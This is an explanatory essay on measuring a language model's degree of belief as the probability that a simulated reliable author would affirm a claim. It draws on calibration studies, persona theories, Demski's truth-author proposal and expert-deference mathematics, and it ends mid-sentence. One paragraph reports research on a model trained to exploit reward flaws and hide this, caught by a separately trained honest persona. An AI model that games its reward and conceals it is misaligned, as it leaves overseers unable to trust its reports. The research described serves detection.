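# Reading a language model's credence from what it predicts a reliable author would say

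## Credence and simulated authors in a language model

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large collection of documents, that computes how probable each continuation of a text is. People who use such models often want to know how strongly the information in the model supports some claim. The probability of a continuation can differ from this support because the documents have many authors, some of them wrong, and a good prediction of the next sentence depends on who is writing as well as on the facts. One proposal takes the model's degree of belief in a claim to be the probability it gives to a reliable, well-informed writer asserting that claim.

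### Prediction, credence and calibration

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which gives a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens before it. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. To produce text, a program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "Who directed Fight Club?" it may draw "David", and then "Fincher".

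A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1. Token probabilities also run from 0 to 1, but Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that they apply to pieces of text rather than propositions. If a model is asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, the probability of "Yes" leaves out the probability of other affirmative answers, such as "sure" and "absolutely". Dividing the total probability of all affirmative tokens by the total for affirmative and negative tokens still leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which express an attitude to the question but are neither affirmative nor negative. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities. A readout is a rule that turns token probabilities into one number for a proposition, and Keeling and Street found fault with each simple readout they considered. They also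 regard the evidence that models have credences at all as inconclusive.

Calibration is easier to test, because it compares probabilities with outcomes and requires no view about belief. About 70% of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability turn out true. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration on open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris"), and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics problems when they answered without first writing out their reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because training tends to make simple improvements to a model's predictions, and correcting miscalibration is one.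 If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, shifting some probability away from its most common answers to those questions would improve its predictions.

Those were base models, meaning models trained only to predict text. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to act as an assistant, usually by having it complete dialogues with a user and reinforcing the responses they prefer. This further training tends to damage calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. It measures the calibration gap by sorting the models' probabilities into ten bands and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bands. Post-training raised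 accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but widened the calibration gap by 13.1 points, and putting the questions in chat format widened it by another 2.7. For the larger Qwen3 model, the gap grew from about 4 points to nearly 14. The training objective seems to matter more than the dialogues themselves. Nakkiran and colleagues studied three models of one lineage and found that calibration stayed fairly good after further training to predict example responses, but not after training on preferences between responses.

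A base model is trained to predict text. Where the people who wrote the answers were right, as in question sets with an answer key, predicting the text well also means predicting the facts well. On a subject where many writers repeat a myth, a model can predict the text perfectly and still assign a high probability to a false claim. Good calibration on trivia therefore does not make a base model's probabilities a guide to the truth in general.

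### Truthful and honest

What a speaker asserts can fail to match the world or fail to match the speaker's own beliefs. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give the two properties separate names. A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true. It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S. They add a third term, undeluded, for a system whose beliefs are true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs is not. (These are the strict definitions. In practice they count a system as truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.)

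Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI, partly because honesty is harder to check. Checking honesty requires an account of what the system believes, whereas checking truthfulness means comparing its statements with the world. They take no firm position on how to give such an account, but they expect good ascriptions of belief to predict what the system does where it acts competently and to correspond to the computations behind its behaviour. They also prefer truthfulness because, if training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood.

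Human writers can also be honest without being truthful, as when someone sincerely warns that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Evans and colleagues used that superstition as their example of a falsehood that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, would still produce when prompted to answer accurately. Selecting only for sincere authors would not remove it, because most of the people who wrote it down believed it.

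### The mixture over authors

The dependence of a prediction on who is writing has a simple mathematical form:

P(answer | text) = Σ P(author | text) × P(answer | author, text)

The sum runs over all the authors who might have written the text so far. In each term, the first factor is the author's weight, which is the probability that this author is writing. The second is the probability that this author would go on to give the answer. The equation is just the law of total probability, and it holds for any body of text that has authors.

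Whether the mixture formula describes a trained network is an empirical question. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the formula as an integral over author states, which include a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals, so an "author" is more a person in a particular state than a named individual. They argue that training by prediction pushes a base model's distribution towards that of human writers, and that the two would converge given enough representative text. A model that matches human writing should assign real human replies about the same probability as its own. On recorded conversations, the base models in seven pairs came close to this, but their post-trained versions gave their own outputs much higher probability than the human replies. Kang and colleagues attribute this to post-training for a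 single consistent voice, after which the weights on different personalities hardly change with the text. The formula therefore describes a base model better than it describes an assistant.

A small example with illustrative figures shows how the mixture affects the answer to a factual question. The text contains the question "What happens if you break a mirror?", and two kinds of author might be answering it. One kind is "truthful", which here means only that these authors mostly state what is true on questions like this one.

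| Possible authors | Weight | Probability of answering "nothing" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
| Superstitious | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All | 1.0 | | 0.61 |

The raw probability of "nothing" is 0.61. This is exactly right as a forecast of the text, but it matches neither kind of author, because truthful authors nearly always give that answer and the others seldom do. Conditioning on truthful authors removes the second row and raises the weight of the first to 1, so the probability becomes 0.95.

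The raw figure also changes for reasons unrelated to mirrors. Suppose the text already contains a remark that black cats are unlucky, which superstitious authors are four times as likely to write as truthful ones. By Bayes' rule, the weight of the truthful authors falls from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.27, and the probability of "nothing" falls from 0.61 to about 0.33. The remark is evidence about who is writing, not about what happens when a mirror breaks. If the 0.61 had been a credence about mirrors, the remark should not have cut it nearly in half.

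In practice, conditioning means supplying a text, a label or an internal setting that shifts the weights, perhaps only partially, rather than simply deleting a row. A heading that raised the truthful authors' weight to 0.9 would give a probability of 0.865, because the superstitious authors would still have some weight.

### An incoherent encyclopedia

The formula doesn't guarantee that a network trained only on text will keep track of authors, since the text isn't labeled by author. Andreas tested this in 2022 in a very small artificial world. A set of propositions describes the world, and three types of author write about it. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors a different set, and O-type authors everything in both, including contradictions. Equal numbers of each type write an encyclopedia in which each article has a single author and lists things that author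 believes.

Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long and without author labels, and trained a small recurrent network on them. The network processes one token at a time and carries a hidden state, which summarizes the tokens so far, from each step to the next. Of the articles the trained network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. The network had roughly preserved the proportions of the author types and had mostly not blended them within an article.

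A linear classifier applied to the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98% accuracy, which may be close to the maximum possible. If each token is one proposition and the two belief sets are the same size and don't overlap, one in sixteen articles by O-type authors will open with five propositions from the same set, which makes the opening indistinguishable from that of an A-type or B-type author. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so even a perfect classifier would mislabel about 2% of all articles.

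The hidden state also largely controlled what the network wrote. Andreas averaged the hidden states the network produced on A-type articles and started generation from that average, which conditioned the network without any words in the prompt. The output was A-type 89% of the time and O-type otherwise.

Andreas describes a similar, earlier result from real text. Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. It predicted whether a film review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and holding it at an extreme value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Being pleased with a product is very different from being reliable about the world, but Joshi and colleagues have since argued that models also group truthful authors together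 as a "truthful persona".

Andreas concluded that the network trained on the encyclopedia is not an agent with a view of its world, because it contradicts itself from one article to the next, even though the right hidden state makes it write like such an agent. Andreas argues that the same is true of any language model trained on authors whose beliefs conflict, so there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. Beliefs belong to the individual authors it simulates in a given context.

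The experiment supports the first half of this more firmly than the second. The A-type and B-type authors are symmetrical in the encyclopedia, and no article contains any sign of which set of propositions is true, so a network trained on it has no evidence on which to base a credence of its own. Real text is asymmetrical because it records measurements, failed predictions and corrections. A network might predict all of that better by using one shared picture of the world for the many authors it simulates, and the toy experiment doesn't rule this out.

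### Whose answer is it?

Later writers have mostly kept Andreas's picture but disagree about which entity has beliefs, and in what sense. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a post-trained model as still simulating a character, "the Assistant", whose traits post-training has refined. They think it sensible to ascribe beliefs to that character and more doubtful to ascribe them to the underlying network, and they are unsure how complete their account is. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers assigns "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation thread. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) say that simulated characters may even have beliefs in the full sense, if having beliefs amounts to being efficiently predictable by someone who attributes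 them.

Marks and colleagues also give an example that shows why an account of a model's credence must include the network as well as the author it simulates. A character in a novel states that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too, and the sentence would be the same in either case. Similarly, a language model may make a false statement because it is accurately simulating a mistaken author, or because the network lacks the correct information, whichever author it simulates.

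Some evidence suggests that information of this kind changes little when the speaker changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and examined them with truth probes, simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After training on in-character examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered as the character about 98% of the time, but falsehoods the character would have believed moved only 0.05 towards the true end. Prompting alone also changed the answers but had little effect on the probe scores. Some other kinds of training had larger effects. In a model that training had made broadly malicious, scores for falsehoods about historical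 atrocities shifted by 0.28.

So a network can write as Darwin while its internal sorting of true from false barely changes. This counts against looking for beliefs only in the simulated authors, but it does not show whose beliefs these would be. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may instead track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also worked with post-trained models, so the steady signal could belong to the Assistant, which is itself one of the characters. If every answer comes from some simulated author, it is unclear whether any one author's answer is the model's own.

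## The proposal and its premises

One way to settle whose answer counts is to choose the author in advance. The proposal takes a model's credence in a proposition A to be the probability the model gives to a reliable, well-informed author affirming A when someone asks:

credence in A = P(author affirms A | author is reliable, someone asks whether A)

A reliable author, for now, is one who answers sincerely and knows enough to be right most of the time.

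Nobody seems to have published the proposal in exactly this form. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's credence from its answers to yes-or-no questions, but does not specify an author whose answers the model should predict. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of reasoning agents, described a reliable author in 2025 without defining a credence. Several writers, some of them critics, supplied the steps that connect the two ideas.

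### Measuring a credence or defining one

The equation can mean two things. On the measuring version, the model's credence in A is an internal state that exists independently of the predicted answer. The prediction measures that credence as a thermometer measures temperature, and the measurement can be wrong. On the constitutive version, having a credence of 0.8 in A is nothing more than giving a 0.8 probability that a reliable author would affirm A. The readout then cannot differ from the credence, although the credence may still be inaccurate.

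Suppose a model's internal activity distinguishes patients with a disease from healthy people better than any doctor can, and it indicates that a particular patient is ill, but the model predicts that a good doctor would call this patient healthy. On the measuring version, the readout is wrong about the model's credence. On the constitutive version, the model's credence that the patient is ill is low, and the internal information does not count as a belief. That is hard to defend if the same information guides what the model does elsewhere, such as which tests it orders. The measuring version avoids this difficulty, but it needs an account of what the credence is apart from the readout, so that there is something to check the readings against.

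Theorists of human decisions are divided in a similar way. Keeling and Street contrast mentalists, for whom credences are real states that help to cause behaviour, with behaviourists, for whom they are formal constructs that a theorist derives from an agent's choices. The constitutive version is close to behaviourism, but it starts from predicted speech rather than choices. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models usually mean real states, because many of them want honest models and worry about imitation. They quote Lin and colleagues, who warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person, and Askell and colleagues, who think it is not enough for a model to imitate a humble and honest expert.

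The proposal relies on the model imitating an expert. Defenders of the measuring version can accept both warnings and treat the imitation as evidence about something else, but defenders of the constitutive version must either reject the warnings or explain how predicting an expert's answer can amount to believing it.

The measuring version has a further problem if the heading that specifies the author changes the model's credence, because the measurement then alters what it is meant to measure. Sturgeon and colleagues mention a similar argument about lie detection: a prompt can change a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts itself between two contexts may not be lying in either.

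### The argument in four steps

The case for the proposal runs as follows.

1. The model separates authors by reliability.
2. It predicts that reliable authors say what is true.
3. Its prediction of a reliable author therefore carries its own estimate of what is true.
4. That estimate deserves the name credence.

To predict text well, a model has to distinguish between authors to some extent. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic give the example of a base model continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the continuation, David writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that to produce this, the model has to represent what Linda and David each believe and want, and what the story's author is doing. But a model could keep track of beliefs without keeping track of which ones tend to be true. Premise 1 would be false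 if the network sorted authors by something that merely accompanies reliability, such as formal prose. Conditioning on a professor would then raise the weight of everyone who writes like one, including the defenders of discredited theories. The premise would also be false if the network represented competence in chess and competence in medicine but nothing more general, although a version of the proposal restricted to one field could still work.

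Premise 2 needs the words "when someone asks" because a question makes both "yes" and "no" worth saying. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) begins with "uniformly truthful speakers", who pick true sentences at random, and then replaces them with more realistic ones, since people aim to be informative and there is no uniform distribution over infinitely many true sentences. Unless asked, a reliable author will almost never say that Paris has more than nine inhabitants, so the probability of that sentence is tiny even though the claim is certain.

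A language model asked to write as a truthful person may still write falsehoods. *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating* presents reviews that a model wrote of films that do not exist, in the voices of characters known for being truthful. Such characters should have said they had never heard of the films. This probably happened because people who have not heard of a film do not publish reviews of it, so a text that starts as a review nearly always continues as one, however honest its supposed author. Premise 2 is false in such cases, and also when reliable people share a mistake. Most competent geologists of 1930 would have denied that continents move, so an accurate prediction of their answers would have been wrong about this.

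The step to premise 3 assumes that a forecaster predicting an honest and well-placed witness must estimate what happened, using whatever evidence is available. A network can do this only if it has information that is not tied to a single speaker. *implications of simulators* distinguishes the parts of a network that help select which speaker to simulate from the parts used in every simulation. Researchers can make a model write that Steve Jobs was the CEO of Microsoft by changing a small fraction of its parameters, and the post treats this as the kind of fact that every simulation uses. It also cites a finding that truth is easier to recover from a model's internal activity than from its answers to direct questions with no speaker specified. So the model has some information that its default answers leave out, but the finding does not establish whether naming a reliable speaker brings it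 out.

Premise 3 would fail if the network predicted experts by recalling what experts have written, because its output would then be only an estimate of expert opinion. Nobody could detect this from the output alone on a well-documented question, so a test based on output would need questions that no expert has yet answered. The premise would also fail if the network had relevant information that it did not use when imitating reliable people, as in the example of the doctor.

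### An author who knows as much as possible

Demski's 2025 plan amounts to building a model for which the first three premises hold. Demski objects that developers conflate three jobs: extrapolating text, telling the truth and behaving well. The plan would give each job its own layer.

In the first layer, the network learns to predict text together with facts about its origin, such as author and date. Some documents are labelled with their author's name, and the network infers the author of the rest. Each author has a vector, a list of numbers that the network takes as an extra input and that training adjusts to help predict that author's writing. Because the vectors are explicit, a user can set one to a point between two authors' vectors, or to represent a writer who never existed.

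The purpose of the second layer is to find a vector for an author who knows as much as possible. If the space of vectors had a direction for being knowledgeable, a user could choose a vector at its far end. Demski thinks it more realistic to train the whole network further until it supports such an author. This truth-oriented author would be trained on questions and answers, including exercises in acting like each of the other authors in the system. This is meant to give one author all the knowledge that the network otherwise shows only when it imitates other people. The network should still imitate everyone else as well as before. The third layer is another author, trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, who relies on the truth layer to reason about what is good. Most users would talk to this author.

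A well-informed propagandist also belongs at the far end of the knowledgeable direction, so the truth-oriented training has to select for saying what is true as well as for knowing it. Demski remarks that the truth-oriented author is real, because it is the AI that developers are training, and that the training texts are evidence of how it writes. After this training, the network is therefore no longer predicting an independent expert. Demski has designed a model whose credences would be easy to read, rather than a way to read the credences of a model that already exists. The plan includes no experiment and no specific architecture.

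*Split Personality Training* describes a similar system that has been built and tested. Its developers trained an "honest persona" into a small set of extra parameters that stay switched off in normal use. After the main model has responded, they switch the parameters on and insert a trigger phrase, and the persona reviews the response with access to the main model's internal states. They tested it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward and hide it, and the persona was 96% accurate overall. A specially trained persona can therefore report things that the main model conceals. However, the persona was judging the model's own conduct, which is quite different from giving a graded estimate of whether an arbitrary claim about the world is true.

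In a second post, *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Demski explains why labels should give better control than prompts. A base model's predictions depend on a heading's layout and omissions as well as its content. Trustworthy writers seldom call themselves highly reliable experts, but sellers of miracle cures often do, so a heading that describes the author this way could make the model give less weight to the trustworthy authors it was meant to select. A label that developers attach consistently throughout training does not carry this association with untrustworthy writers.

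Labels can also pick up unwanted associations. If most of the documents with an author label were academic papers, conditioning on any author would push the output towards academic style, and Demski wants training to prevent this. One safeguard is invertibility, where the way the network infers labels from text should be consistent, by Bayes' rule, with the way it generates text from labels. If a network can distinguish its own imitation of an author from the author's actual writing, it has information about the author that it isn't using in the imitation. By the same reasoning, a network that could identify the unreliable sentences in its imitation of a reliable author would have information that it hadn't used in writing them.

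Demski also wants answers to factual questions to stay the same when the questions are reworded. This would address Keeling and Street's complaint that rewording a question changes the probabilities. Demski concedes that labels do not reveal how a network generalises. A model asked for news from 2030 might still draw on science fiction, and a label for reliability might likewise come to mean something else to the model.

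### From "yes" and "no" to a number

Demski's author still needs a readout, and Hofweber and colleagues supply one that they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They add up the probabilities of all replies that assent to "Is it the case that p?" and call the total as(p), and they do the same for the replies that dissent, ds(p). The credence is a ratio that leaves out evasions, such as a statement that an AI cannot discuss the matter:

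cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

In practice, they allow an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no". They do not instruct the model to answer with one of those two words, because the instruction would change the text the model continues. A reliable-author prefix r changes that text on purpose, and the readout becomes cr(p | r) = as(p | r) / (as(p | r) + ds(p | r)).

Take the false claim that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and suppose the author responding to it is equally likely to be careful or casual. The figures are invented.

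| Author | Weight | "Yes" | "No" | Anything else | Assent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Casual | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Both | | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

With no prefix, the model's credence in the myth is 0.50, whereas a plain average of the two ratios would be only about 0.38. The credence is higher because dividing by assent plus dissent favours authors who give blunt answers. Casual authors say "yes" or "no" 90% of the time and careful ones only 40%, so casual authors have more than twice the influence despite their equal weight. A prefix that raises the weight of careful authors to 0.9 lowers the credence to 0.18, and one that excludes casual authors lowers it to 0.05.

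Without a prefix, the ratio is like a poll that gives blunt authors extra weight. Betz and Richardson, in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trained models on texts by simulated authors with known beliefs and found that the models aggregate the authors' judgments. They connect this with the inconsistency of model output. A poll's results can be inconsistent even when every voter is consistent. If a third of authors accept both p and q, a third accept only p and a third accept only q, then two thirds accept p and two thirds accept q, but two thirds reject "p and q". A prefix that selects authors who agree with one another removes this source of inconsistency.

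The Minimal Assent Connection has the same form as the last of the readouts that Keeling and Street considered, which they rejected because it ignores replies such as "probably". Hofweber and colleagues leave such replies out deliberately. They argue that whether "I am certain" is an appropriate thing to say depends on how strong the credence is, so it should not help to determine the credence. This is reasonable for "I am certain that p", which contains a plain assertion of p that a researcher can count separately. It works less well for "probably", where the hedge is the whole answer. The prefix makes this problem worse, because more careful authors hedge more often and the formula then discards more of the answer. An author who is 70% sure might reply "probably" 80% of the time, "yes" 19% and "no" 1%, and the ratio would be 0.95.

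The ratio is limited in two further ways. Its definition does not require credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues regard adding up to 1 as a norm that a rational model would meet, and they think a base model trained on inconsistent text might well assign both a credence above 0.5. They also call the result "revealed belief", because it comes from the model's replies, and accept that the measure fails for a model that can lie.

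### Does the estimate deserve the name credence?

Someone who only wants accurate probabilities does not need premise 4, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model is honest as well as truthful.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a base model has no beliefs, even if its internal states represent the world. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that one is head chef at a French restaurant when one is not. Whether a base model's state is defective depends on the model's task, which is to capture how text continues. A state that represents the world falsely but improves the predictions is therefore not defective. The argument applies equally to a network that contains a full model of the world and of the people who write about it, since the accuracy of that model is only a means to predicting text. Carrying information is also not enough for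 belief, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife even though the snow has no beliefs about animals.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply to a simpler form of this objection, that a language model knows nothing because all it does is predict sequences. They consider it a mistake to infer how a system works from what it is for. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth, at least in some domains, because doing so helped them reproduce. A network might likewise mark sentences internally as true or false and use those marks to produce its output. Herrmann and Levinstein propose calling such a state belief-like to the degree that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used in producing the output.

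The reply shows that a text predictor can track truth. Hofweber and colleagues accept this but deny that tracking truth as a means to another end is enough for belief, so the reply does not fully answer them. The comparison with evolution still challenges their view. If a human belief can have truth as its standard even though natural selection favoured it only for its effects on survival, they need to explain why a network's state cannot acquire that standard in the same way.

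Their conclusion is narrower than the argument first suggests. They think that a model's states can come to have truth as their standard if developers reward it for truthful answers, connect it to the world through something like a camera, or train it on text selected for being true. In the last case, selecting true text has to be part of the purpose of the training, so text that just happens to be true would not be enough. They acknowledge that human raters may reward answers they believe rather than answers that are true.

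On this view, a reliable-author prefix cannot by itself turn a base model's states into beliefs, because it selects among things the model has already learned and does not change the purpose of the training. Demski's truth-oriented training could turn a model's states into beliefs, because developers select for truth while the network is still learning. The constitutive version is therefore more likely to hold for Demski's model than for a base model given a reliable-author prefix.

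Keeling and Street's doubt is about the evidence. They accept that truth probes do better than chance, but argue that a network with something like desires would pass the same test if the strength of its desires happened to correlate with truth. Even if the probes detect a belief-like state, that state might not come in degrees, as a credence must. They add that if researchers meant credences in the behaviourist sense, the appropriate evidence would be consistent choices, which researchers were not offering in 2024.

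Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, have since provided evidence of that kind. They gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: deciding whether to test patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in transcripts of a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 different outputs, including stated probabilities, plain decisions and bets at given odds. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, accounts for all 16. They required the log odds of each yes-or-no decision to be a linear function of the log odds of z, because without some restriction of this kind one number could encode any behaviour and the test would be uninformative.

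For the most capable models, the z inferred from stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, and the z inferred from decisions predicted the stated probabilities well. The predictions put outcomes in the right order in 80% to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable.

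This is good evidence for credences in the behaviourist sense, at least in these domains. Smolin and Wilder set aside whether belief is nothing more than being predictable in this way, so a mentalist can still deny that the models have credences. They also found that z changes while a model reasons through a case, which suggests that a credence sometimes belongs to a particular run of the model rather than to the network itself. Reading the probability of "yes" immediately after the question would therefore record only the credence before any reasoning. Researchers could also use this method to test the measuring version directly, by inferring z from a model's decisions and checking whether the assent ratio is closer to z with or without a reliable-author prefix.

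## When the predicted statement equals the model's probability

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in some claim A, in the sense of the measuring version, and its predictions about authors are consistent with that credence under the rules of probability. The probability it gives to a reliable author answering "yes" may be 0.7, but it may also be 0.66, 1 or 0, depending on what the author knows that the model doesn't and how sure the author has to be before speaking.

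### Authors who answer yes or no

In the simplest case, the author is omniscient and sincere and has to answer "yes" or "no". This author says "yes" exactly when A is true, so a model that gives A a probability of 0.7 should also give "yes" a probability of 0.7. The model does not need to know whether A is true, because predicting the answer is the same task as predicting the fact.

Now take an author who is right 90% of the time, whether A is true or false. This author says "yes" correctly if A is true and mistakenly if it is false:

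P("yes") = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

For an author with accuracy r and a model with credence p, the probability of "yes" is rp + (1 − r)(1 − p). The author's errors pull it towards 0.5. Anyone who knows r can undo this:

p = (P("yes") − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1)

If the model treats the author as right 90% of the time (r = 0.9) and predicts a "yes" with probability 0.66, its credence is (0.66 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.7. If its predictions actually treat the author as right only 80% of the time, the same credence gives a "yes" probability of 0.62, and a researcher who assumes 90% will calculate a credence of 0.65. Small errors in the probability of "yes" also grow, because the formula divides by 2r − 1. An error of 0.01 becomes 0.0125 when r is 0.9 and 0.05 when r is 0.6. When r is 0.5, the author's answers are unrelated to the truth, so the credence can't be calculated from the prediction.

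Accuracy may also differ between true and false claims. Suppose an author accepts 95% of true claims and 15% of false ones. If the model's credence is 0.7, the author says "yes" with probability 0.71. The two numbers are close only by coincidence, since a credence of 0.1 would give a probability of 0.23. The model's credence is then (P("yes") − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15).

These calculations assume that the model cannot foresee the author's mistakes. That assumption fails for an author who has exactly the model's evidence and says whatever seems more likely. This author says "yes" with probability 1 whether the credence is 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99, so the readout shows only which side of 0.5 the credence is on. This is a realistic problem for open questions, such as whether Mars ever had life. If the best-informed people all lean slightly the same way, nearly all of them will give the same answer when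 they have to choose.

Suppose the evidence supports a set of claims to degree 0.7. An author who always says "yes" to them is right 70% of the time, and the readout is 1. Another author might also be right 70% of the time but make mistakes that the model cannot foresee. That author would say "yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the readout is 0.58. A heading that specifies only how often the author is right therefore doesn't determine what credence a readout represents.

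A cautious author speaks only when more than 95% sure. With only the model's evidence, this author says neither "yes" nor "no", so the assent ratio from the Minimal Assent Connection becomes zero divided by zero. The ratio can still be calculated if the author may have looked into the matter. Suppose the model's credence is 0.7 and there is a 0.5 chance that the author has found out the answer, regardless of which answer is true. The probability of "yes" is then 0.35 and that of "no" is 0.15, so the ratio is 0.7, the same as the model's credence. But some claims are easier to confirm than to refute. One sighting can show that a rare bird lives on an island, while no search can completely rule it out. If the author finds out with probability 0.6 when the bird is there and 0.2 when it isn't, "yes" has probability 0.42 and "no" 0.06, and the ratio rises to 0.875.

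People would ordinarily call most of these authors reliable. On the measuring version, they are like instruments with different scales, some too coarse to be useful. They are a bigger problem for the constitutive version, which would give the same model a credence of 0.7, 0.66, 1 or none at all in the same claim, depending on which author the definition refers to.

### Asking for a probability

Asking "How probable is A?" avoids much of this trouble. An author with the model's evidence replies "70%". The cautious author can say this too, because stating a probability of 70% does not require being 95% sure of A.

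An author who has evidence the model lacks may give a different number. Suppose a doctor has seen a test result that the model hasn't, and the model assigns probability 2/3 to the doctor's credence being 0.9 and 1/3 to its being 0.3. The model's credence is again the mean of the whole distribution, 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. But the most likely single statement is "90%", so a program that always picks the most probable answer will print "90%" every time. A program that samples from the distribution will print "90%" about two-thirds of the time and "30%" otherwise, but never "70%".

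In the table, the author who is right 90% of the time starts from the model's credence of 0.7, sees a sign that is right 90% of the time, and updates by Bayes' rule.

| Author | Probability of "yes" | Stated probability | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | 0.70 | 100% (chance 0.70) or 0% (0.30) | 0.70 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.66 | 95% (0.66) or 21% (0.34) | 0.70 |
| Same evidence as the model | 1 | 70% | 0.70 |
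| Same evidence, cautious | 0 | 70% | 0.70 |
| Doctor with a test result | 0.67 | 90% (0.67) or 30% (0.33) | 0.70 |

### Why the mean is right

The means agree because the model defers to every author in the table. Write C for the model's credences and E for the author's credence in A, which the model may not know. The model defers to the author about A if, for every value x that E might have,

C(A | E = x) = x

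The philosopher Haim Gaifman used this idea in 1988 to define an expert. According to Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, Gaifman defined an expert as someone whose probability an agent adopts merely on learning what it is. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses the example of a weather forecaster. If she gives rain a probability of 60%, the person who defers to her does too.

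The other ingredient is the law of total expectation. The probability of A is an average of its probabilities given each value of E, weighted by how probable those values are:

C(A) = Σ C(E = x) × C(A | E = x)

Deference allows x to replace the last factor:

C(A) = Σ C(E = x) × x

The right-hand side is the mean of the author's credence. If the author states probabilities sincerely, the mean of those stated probabilities therefore equals the model's credence. The proof does not require the author to be nearly certain, or even right most of the time.

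Philosophers developed this theory for human advisers, objective chances and people's own future opinions. Applying the theory to a language model and an author the model simulates is an extrapolation. The algebra carries over only to the extent that the network's probabilities obey the rules the proof uses.

The proof only requires the model to defer to the author about A. A stronger condition is that the model would adopt all of the author's credences on learning them all. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, calls these local and global deference and explains the difference with an example of Gaifman's. An agent finds three possibilities, 1, 2 and 3, equally likely. In each, an expert divides credence equally between the true possibility and the next one, where 1 follows 3. If the agent learns the expert's credence in any single proposition, it should adopt that credence. But the expert's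 credences taken together reveal which possibility is true, so an agent who learns them all should become certain of that possibility, while the expert gives it only 50%.

The expert's credence in "1 or 2" is 1 in the first possibility and 1/2 in the other two, so the mean is still 2/3, the agent's own credence. Gallow proves that local and global deference can differ only in circular arrangements of this kind, so we can safely ignore the difference when reading out a model's credence.

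### More data or better judgement

Whether to defer to an author depends on what makes the author an expert. *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) distinguishes experts who have more data from those who are better at analysing it. Elga similarly separates deferring to a forecaster's information from deferring to her judgement.

Deference is easy to justify when the author has more data than the model. Suppose the author started from the model's credences, knows everything the model knows, and has updated correctly on some further evidence. Any evidence that would bring this author to 0.9 would also bring the model to 0.9. Learning only that the author is at 0.9 should therefore bring the model to 0.9 too.

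An author who analyses better may lack something the model has. In Elga's example, someone has been secretly seeding the clouds, and the forecaster, unaware of this, gives rain a probability of 5%. It would be wrong to adopt her 5%, but also wrong to ignore her. The right credence is roughly the one she would have if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a guru:

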